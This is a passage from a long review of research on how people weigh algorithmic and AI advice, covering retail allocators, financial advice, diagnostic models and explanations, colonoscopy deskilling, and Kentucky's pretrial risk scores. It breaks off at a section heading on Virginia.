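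Some independent evidence suggests that human involvement can raise acceptance. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a bank, where customers were more likely to follow advice that a human adviser and an AI had produced together than advice from the AI alone, especially on riskier investments. Customers gained financially from following the joint advice, but a belief that the human had improved it did not explain why they followed it. At Tapestry, colleagues' involvement also mattered when people were uncertain, although a bank customer's relationship with an adviser is quite different from an allocator's with a co-worker.

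Bonezzi (2022) suggests why a human presence might be reassuring. People think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, partly because they project their own way of thinking onto other people, even though both are black boxes to them. An allocator who can't understand the model may still feel they understand the colleagues who tested it, though nobody has examined whether this happened at Tapestry.

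The algorithms also differed in how they calculated their recommendations. Before a holiday weekend, an allocator knows that a three-week average ignores the holiday, and so has good reason to doubt its recommendation. The two algorithms performed similarly on average, but that doesn't remove the problem, because allocators acted on what they believed about each one. A cleaner test would have followed the apartment experiments by showing allocators the same recommendations with and without a readable explanation of how they were produced.

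The interviews can't fill this gap. The researchers interviewed ten decision-makers from one company to explain a result they already had, and people often don't know why they accepted or rejected something. Overconfident troubleshooting is a plausible account of what these allocators did, but the evidence for it would be stronger if the same people had overruled the same number more often once they could see how the rule had produced it.

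The experiment is strong evidence against the assumption that employees will accept an algorithm once they understand it, but weaker evidence for withholding explanations from them. Greater acceptance helped at Tapestry because the recommendations were generally good. If roadworks closed the street outside a store and the model had no data on them, the company would want an allocator who asked where the recommended number came from.

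### Aversion and appreciation

Tapestry's allocators weighed an algorithm's number against their own, so the experiment isn't strictly a test of algorithm aversion, which requires a comparison with advice from a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey made that comparison in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one of their tasks, people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Participants saw an algorithm's forecasts, a human's, both, or neither, and then chose whether the algorithm's or the human's forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human.

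The usual explanation is that people expect other people to make mistakes but expect algorithms to be nearly perfect, so they lose faith in an algorithm when they see it make a mistake. If so, a company that publishes its system's errors, a form of transparency, may drive users towards a worse alternative.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference whether they could adjust them a lot or only slightly. They also made more accurate forecasts as a result. Lack of control can't explain what happened at Tapestry, because allocators could overrule either algorithm. But a limit on the size of adjustments would suit their problem. In the algebra above, a small adjustment improves the recommendation and a large one makes it worse,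 so a cap would keep most of the benefit of the allocators' knowledge while limiting the harm from their overconfidence. It would also block the large correction needed when a street is closed.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received a number they could use to revise their estimates. They moved further towards the number when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

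Both exceptions describe Tapestry's allocators, who were professionals with estimates of their own. Expertise may also explain the contrast with the apartment experiments, where lay people who could see the formula stayed close to its worst price. An allocator has more stories to use in arguing against a formula than someone who has never sold an apartment. This is a guess from comparing separate studies, neither of which varied expertise.

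Much of the apparent conflict between aversion and appreciation comes from differences in what participants had seen and what researchers asked them to do. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* points out that aversion depends on people having seen the algorithm perform. There is little evidence of aversion in the standard two-step advice experiment. Logg and her colleagues used that kind of experiment, and their participants had no record of mistakes to react to. Dietvorst and his colleagues asked participants for an all-or-nothing choice. Someone who refuses to hand a decision over to an algorithm can still move their own estimate halfway towards its number.

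### Preferring one adviser and following another

In November 2026, researchers at City St George's, University of London, reported three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Most participants preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced them about as much. According to a Ukrainian news report, Ракурс's *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей, установили ученые*, participants' belief that AI advice was useful outweighed their dislike of it when they made decisions.

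*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), an earlier poster from the same university, describes two experiments carried out with Andreas Kappes, with 138 and 578 participants. They are probably two of the three reported in 2026, so they don't count as separate evidence. In each round, participants chose an amount to invest, saw advice from an AI or a human, and then chose a final amount. The first experiment ran for 32 rounds and the second for 26, and participants' pay depended on the results. On a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (strong preference for a human), with 50 meaning indifference, the average answer in the first experiment was about 57. On average, participants moved 43% of the way from their first amount to the advice, with no difference between AI and human advisers. The second experiment had the same results.

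An average of 57 is only a mild preference, so unsurprisingly it made little difference. People with strong preferences did take more advice from the adviser they preferred, but people's intention to take the advice was a better predictor of what they did.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) compared recommendations from ChatGPT with those of a financial professional in three experiments, with 1,176 participants and real money at stake. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. The paper suggests that people are unsure what an AI can do until they see its recommendations.

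People can also prefer one adviser without being influenced more by it. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The chatbots also gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models were just as persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas.

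Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance applies to all of these cases, because people's opinions of their advisers poorly predicted how people acted.

AI advice can also move people towards a worse choice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Human advisers whose pay depended on persuading people also moved choices, but by less. The chatbot had just as much influence on participants who learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

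Stradi and Verdickt (2024) ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans and found that investors changed their expectations less in response to an analyst's forecast when the analyst had used AI. The investors considered such forecasts less credible, and they were also less likely to respond when the AI model was more complex. At Tapestry, by contrast, allocators were more willing to accept the more complex model. Perhaps this was because they knew that colleagues had tested it, but no experiment has compared how people respond to complex models with and without such testing.

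One possible explanation for the investment results is that people who are told an analyst used AI have little to react to beyond that label, whereas a chatbot conversation also gives them fluent arguments. This would explain why Stradi and Verdickt found resistance where Greubel and colleagues found strong influence. It does not explain Cheung's result, since those chatbots argued at length and had no effect. Donations may depend more on what people care about than on facts they could be wrong about, but then judgments about the moral dilemmas should have been equally hard to influence, and they were not. Some of the disagreement may also reflect changes in the advice, since the studies span more than a decade in which the systems called "algorithms" went from regression formulas to chatbots.

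### Showing people how predictions turned out

Another kind of transparency is to tell people what happened after each prediction. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this with information about how the model worked. In two experiments, 800 and 711 participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's predictions for the same couples and could revise their own. More accurate participants earned more.

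Some participants also saw a bar chart of the facts that mattered most to the model overall, and others saw a chart of the facts that mattered most to the prediction they were shown. After each final answer, some participants in each group learned how the couple's story had ended. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in standard deviations, for the effect of each kind of information on the weight of advice.

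| Information added | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the couple actually did | 0.163 to 0.443 | 0.103 to 0.439 |
| Facts that mattered to the model overall | 0.009 to 0.289 | −0.078 to 0.257 |
| Facts that mattered to this prediction | −0.004 to 0.273 | −0.030 to 0.304 |

Only outcome feedback clearly raised reliance in both experiments. Its effect was around 0.3 standard deviations, about twice that of either chart, but the intervals overlap, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The charts' effect also depended on how the researchers treated cases where a participant's first estimate was already close to the AI's. Combining feedback with a chart brought no extra benefit.

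Neither kind of information improved accuracy by much. The handbag algebra shows how this can happen, since raising the weight on the recommendation from 0.7 to 0.8 reduces an allocator's typical error only from 9.2 items to 8.9. A manager might therefore see a clear increase in reliance without noticing fewer stockouts.

Both this experiment and the one from 2015 showed people how an algorithm's predictions turned out, but people turned away from the algorithm in 2015 and moved closer to it here. The form of the predictions may be part of the reason. A prediction of a student's exact rank is visibly wrong almost every time, whereas a 70% chance of a second date is not plainly wrong if the couple never meet again. Ahn and colleagues also let people move part of the way towards each prediction, while Dietvorst and his colleagues made them choose one forecaster. Nobody has varied these features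 within one experiment, so these explanations remain conjecture.

Other evidence suggests that outcome feedback works less well where outcomes depend heavily on luck, as in investing, where a sound choice can lose money for months. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, people followed ChatGPT more than the professional, but this preference weakened once they saw their investments' interim results, which distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical records of successes and failures and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record changed people's beliefs most when they thought it was a human's, so an algorithm may get less credit than a person for the same performance.

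In a stockroom, feedback is also incomplete. Suppose the readable rule recommends 7 handbags, the allocator sends 12, and the store sells 9. The allocator can then work out that 7 would have been two too few. But if the allocator sends 5 and all 5 sell, the store records a stockout but not how many more customers wanted the bag, so the allocator can't tell whether 7 would have been right. Judges who overrule a risk score by detaining someone have a similar problem, since they never find out what that person would have done if released. To learn from such overrides, a company would have to record each rejected recommendation and sometimes send the recommended number anyway, even when its allocators are sure it is wrong.

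## Doctors given explanations by a faulty diagnostic model

A retailer can check its allocators' overrides by sometimes sending the recommended number anyway, but a hospital can't treat patients on advice its doctors believe is wrong. Researchers who study medical decision aids therefore often use vignettes, descriptions of patients whose diagnosis the researchers already know. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, *JAMA*, December 2023) used vignettes to test whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI model's errors. Recent regulatory guidance had called for models to include explanations for this purpose, but nobody had established that they worked.

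### A deliberately biased model

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. Each vignette described a patient with acute respiratory failure, meaning that the lungs had suddenly stopped working adequately. It included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

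Clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and later diagnosed six with it. For three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had biased to make the same kind of mistake systematically. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see predictions alone and 226 to see them with an explanation that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

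| Advice | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be chance. Given that interval, explanations could also have undone more than half of the harm done by the biased model. They clearly did not undo all of it, because clinicians with a biased model and an explanation still did much worse than clinicians with no model.

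These clinicians were slightly more accurate with explanations than without them, for both models. If the explanations had simply made every prediction more persuasive, accuracy with the biased model would have fallen further. The explanations therefore did not mislead clinicians in the way that Bansal and colleagues' highlighted words misled readers of reviews, and the result suggests that they were weak rather than deceptive.

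A hospital might accept some bias in exchange for better diagnoses overall. Suppose its model is biased for a share s of patients and sound for the rest. Without explanations, the average change in doctors' accuracy is 2.9 × (1 − s) − 11.3 × s points, which reaches zero when s is about 20%. With explanations, it reaches zero at about 33%. The underlying estimates are too uncertain to rely on the difference between these figures. But in either case, a model biased for one patient in ten would raise average accuracy, and a hospital that looked only at the average would not notice how much worse its doctors had become at diagnosing those patients.

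### Why the highlighted regions didn't expose the fault

The explanations did contain evidence of the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models used irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Low bone density is a sign of age and does not show what is wrong with someone's lungs.

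In Weller's husky example, the highlighted snow lay outside the animal, so anyone could see that the model had used the wrong part of the image. On a chest X-ray, the ribs and spine overlap the lungs and heart. A highlighted patch where they overlap could mean that the model used the bone or the tissue behind it, and a clinician who expects a lung disease will naturally assume it used the tissue.

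Even a clinician who realised that the model was using bone would have had to connect bone density with age, and then suspect that the model was treating old age as a symptom. That kind of fault is easiest to see across many patients. A developer can compare hundreds of highlighted images, but each of these clinicians saw only three biased predictions and three sound ones.

A clinician who spotted the fault and rejected the model's diagnosis would still have had to find the right one, whereas a car buyer only has to judge whether a price is reasonable. Without AI, these clinicians were right 73% of the time.

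### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors increasingly use language models, which can give written reasons for a diagnosis instead of shading parts of an image. Written reasons should be easier to check because they include the findings they rely on.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, answering in their own words. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats, with all of the model's mistakes left in.

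| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no reasoning | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument for one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

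Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for cases where only the diagnosis was wrong, and the higher figure is for cases where the explanation was also wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the full reasoning as when they saw almost none. Part of the gain may have come from the model, which was right in one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was correct. But the advantage disappeared when they compared only cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. That comparison also excluded the cases where the format could have mattered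 most.

The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Perhaps when doctors see a list of alternatives, they assume the alternatives have already been weighed. But the figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format, so one or two unusually persuasive mistakes could account for much of the difference.

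Another approach is to tell doctors how likely the advice is to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from June 2026, reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They assessed six vignettes and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

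The traffic light drew on three other models, so it had a better chance of catching a mistake than the paired verdicts in the used-car experiment, which came from a single model. But the trial probably overstated how well the light works. The other models were unlikely to share an error that a researcher had planted, but they may well share the errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the light would then be green for bad advice. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both.

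Wrong advice has caused similar harm outside these trials. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The review also notes that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, as we would expect if they defer to avoid the effort of checking.

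### Radiologists who gave good predictions too little weight

Doctors can also gain little from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with access to a language model or with only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

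This result doesn't show why physicians gained so little. They might have asked poor questions, skimmed the answers, or read them carefully and disagreed. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) came closer to an explanation by measuring how 227 radiologists changed their estimates when they saw an AI prediction.

The radiologists estimated the probability that a chest X-ray showed each of several abnormalities. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI model's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the model had not used. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five specialist chest radiologists.

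Before starting, participants read how developers had built the model and how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research, and they saw its output for 50 example patients. They also had to answer questions about these materials correctly. In the final survey, only 16% said they thought the model was inaccurate.

The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by about 18%, but their estimates did not become more accurate on average. Clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had useful information that the model lacked. An ideal combination of the radiologists and the model would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

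To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. They worked with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A prediction from the model should multiply a radiologist's odds by some factor F, which is large if the prediction is strong evidence of disease and below 1 if it is evidence against it. In a simplified form, their equation is

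log(final odds) = b × log(F) + d × log(own odds)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the model's evidence (b) and their own (d). The best-fitting estimates for the radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the model's evidence far less weight than their own.

For example, suppose a radiologist believes there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. The model's prediction should multiply those odds by 4, raising the chance to 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's belief rises to only about 30%.

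Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. It isn't necessarily algorithm aversion, because nobody tested whether the radiologists would have listened more to a colleague. Neglect also can't explain why seeing the predictions made radiologists less accurate when the model was uncertain. Someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, and so should end up no worse than before.

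The best explanation was that radiologists also mistakenly treated the model's prediction as independent of their own. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance of disease. The model also gives 30%, because of the same shadow. The prediction adds no new information, so the estimate should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence counts the shadow twice. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the prediction appears to support disease, and with the estimated weights the radiologist's answer rises to about 40%. Giving the model full weight would make this mistake worse, raising the answer to 62%.

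A person with a model can do worse than the model alone. When the model was almost certain that a condition was absent, seeing its prediction helped radiologists, but they kept some of their mistaken doubts and so did worse than the model alone. When the model was uncertain, radiologists did better than the model, but seeing its prediction led them to double-count what they had already noticed. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a hospital should therefore usually give each case either to the model alone or to a radiologist who cannot see the prediction. Even when they assumed that missing a disease was extremely harmful, their best policy sent only about half of the cases to radiologists, mostly without AI.

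This argument against transparency is unusual because it favors hiding accurate information about what the model concluded. It holds only if the radiologists keep making the same mistakes. Training might correct them, and the experiment did not test long experience with one model or regular feedback. The results also varied, and 48% of radiologists improved when they had the predictions. Paying for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the main cause of the mistakes.

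These radiologists may differ less than they seem to from Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians, whose accuracy fell by 11 points when they had a biased model. Anyone who moves partway towards every prediction will appear over-reliant when the predictions are wrong and under-reliant when they are right. The studies also differed in their participants and tasks, since reading X-rays is a radiologist's main job but only part of a hospital physician's.

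Highlighted images might be more useful against double counting than they were against bias. A radiologist who saw that the model had responded to the same faint shadow would have a reason not to count it again. Agarwal and colleagues showed only probabilities, so their experiment didn't test this.

### Finding polyps after months with AI

All of these experiments measured doctors over a short period, but Bainbridge had warned that skills decay without practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this decay in four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI system marks suspicious growths on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations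 in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

The clinics introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. This let the researchers compare examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Nineteen doctors performed the examinations, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

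After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors' adenoma detection rate without it fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was still below the rate before AI was introduced. Someone who compared only days with and without AI would conclude that it helped doctors find more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors who worked without it in those trials had also been using it on other days.

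The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The number of examinations at the clinics rose from 795 to 1,382, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Busier doctors might also look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Rates fell most in the two clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

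Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues dismissed other causes of a change in skill by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a short period. The same argument makes it hard to believe that doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They might instead have become less attentive, a possibility the researchers also raise.

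In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable interpretation of the findings in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may give more attention to others, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. The study's Polish researchers replied that it was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better studies were needed to establish whether the effect was real.

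Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a substitute for the adenoma rate that doesn't require laboratory results.

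| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The increase while using AI was statistically significant only for the inexperienced doctors. Neither group's rate after AI differed reliably from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excluded a fall in odds as large as the one in Poland, though the two studies counted different things.

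The Norwegian study was not an exact replication, because its doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect could disappear after AI is removed, which would fit a lapse in attention better than a lasting loss of skill. But the Norwegian study ran from 2021 to 2025, so the less experienced doctors may have improved through ordinary practice, hiding some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in performance in examinations without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* had called that study "a reassuring signal". For now, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy is suggestive but contradictory.

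### Why explanations depend on skill

There is clearer evidence that skill helps doctors resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

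Inexperienced doctors therefore had the most trouble with wrong suggestions in this experiment, and in Norway they were the ones who gained from AI. A hospital that gives AI to the staff it helps most may be giving it to those least able to notice its mistakes. Explanations can't easily make up for this, because doctors need much of the same knowledge to use them. For example, if the model highlights a bone, a doctor will recognize the mistake only if they know that the disease doesn't show there.

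Some mistakes also come with no explanation. A doctor can examine and dismiss a harmless fold of tissue that a colonoscopy system has marked, but when the system misses an adenoma, only a doctor who is still searching the rest of the screen will find it. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warned that doctors may wait for the system's markings instead of searching systematically. They cited an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when they had AI.

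Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work or simulation with AI switched off, and measure performance both with and without it. These measurements would also help a hospital judge whether its staff remain competent to oversee the system, as the European Union's AI Act requires.

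## Judges and published risk scores

Many American courts use decision aids simple enough for anyone to calculate by hand, unlike the X-ray models in the hospital experiments, which were black boxes to the doctors who used them. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial or must first deposit a sum of money (money bail). *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man couldn't pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. To help with such decisions, many courts give judges a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released.

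### A score anyone can work out

From March 2011 to June 2013, court officers in Kentucky calculated the score by adding up points from this list.

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past twelve months | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanour charge | 2 |
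| Earlier failure to appear on a criminal traffic charge | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. Suppose a woman has a settled address but no verified income (1 point), a case already pending (7), a missed court date for a misdemeanour (2), and one misdemeanour conviction (2). Her total is 12, which is moderate risk. A history of drug abuse would add 2 points and make her high risk.

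The state's pretrial agency built the tool by analysing past Kentucky cases. Until March 2011 the tool used different weights, including 4 points for a missed court date and 5 for a pending case. Under those weights, a man on probation for a violent felony who had once missed court scored 9 and was rated a moderate risk. Under the new ones he scored 5 and was rated a low risk. Comparing the two sets of weights shows what changed, but not which set predicts better.

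Kentucky later adopted the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts to produce three scores. APPR (2022), which publishes the tool's requirements, tells courts to include all nine results and all three scores in every defendant's report. It also forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand, to avoid mistakes.

Courts seem to give up little accuracy by using open, interpretable models. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, cite research in which a rule with two inputs, age and past failures to appear, predicted missed court dates almost as well as machine-learning models with 64 inputs. The harder question is how judges respond to such models.

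### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Most courts introduce predictions of what a defendant will do together with recommendations about what the judge should do, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kentucky introduced them at different times, and Albright (2025) used this as a natural experiment in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

By June 2011, court officers in Kentucky were already telling judges defendants' risk levels by phone, but not the points used to calculate them. A new state law that month recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk and did not change how risk was calculated. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

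Albright examined more than 130,000 cases and found that, with the recommendation, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Judges could already get the risk levels, which suggests that the recommendation affected their decisions by more than telling them how risky a defendant was.

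That figure overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the same law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright therefore looked at defendants close to the cut-off, where a score of 13 brought a recommendation and a score of 14 did not. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. But the gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges heard the first group described as "moderate" risk and the second as "high". The recommendation can therefore account for at most the 6.2-point increase.

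To estimate how often judges had used the risk levels before the law, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk. Both groups had the same recommendation, so a gap between them reflects only the label. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges had consulted the level in about 80% of cases before the law. The estimate is rough because Albright had less than three months of data from that period. After adjusting for this estimate, Albright found that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient bail, so the relative increase was 30% to 40%.

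Albright also checked defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no points, for whom the risk level gave judges almost no information. Before the law, 66% of them got lenient bail, and the share rose by about 15 percentage points afterwards.

The cut-off was a policy decision. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match the judges' practice, the state would have had to recommend lenient bail for scores below 4 instead of below 14. The right cut-off can't be derived from the points table, because it depends on how bad a missed court date is compared with jailing someone who would have turned up.

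### Who takes the blame for a mistake

Albright argues that this happens because a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

In a simplified version of Albright's model, let p be the chance that a defendant will offend or miss court if released, B the blame the judge would face if that happened, and k the average burden on the judge of setting money bail. The judge sets money bail if p × B is greater than k. If B is 20 and k is 2, the judge sets it for anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk is then released without money bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

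Albright's results fit this account but also others. The legislature had made the recommendation, so judges may have followed it out of respect for the law. They may also have followed it to avoid the small effort of giving the reason required for departing from it. The comparison is strong evidence that judges were responding to something other than new information about risk, but it can't show whether that was fear of blame.

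Some anecdotes suggest that a recommendation can shield officials who follow it from blame and draw criticism to those who don't. Albright cites a report that judges in New York, after bail reform, often said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after his office requested low bail for a man who went on to kill people. Critics said, among other things, that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. Both effects depend on other people knowing the recommendation, so publishing it may put more pressure on a judge to follow it, whether or not it is right.

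Elections also test the effect of transparency about the person using the decision aid, because they make judges' decisions more visible without giving judges new information about defendants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) hardly changed.

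We would expect this pattern if judges used the recommendation to protect themselves from blame. If scrutiny had made them better at telling who was dangerous, misconduct should have fallen, and they would have had no obvious reason to stop after the vote. Voters can punish a judge for a crime by someone the judge released, but they never learn that a detained person would have committed no crime if released. Scrutiny from voters therefore pushes judges towards detention even when it is a mistake.

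### Virginia's judges and young defendants

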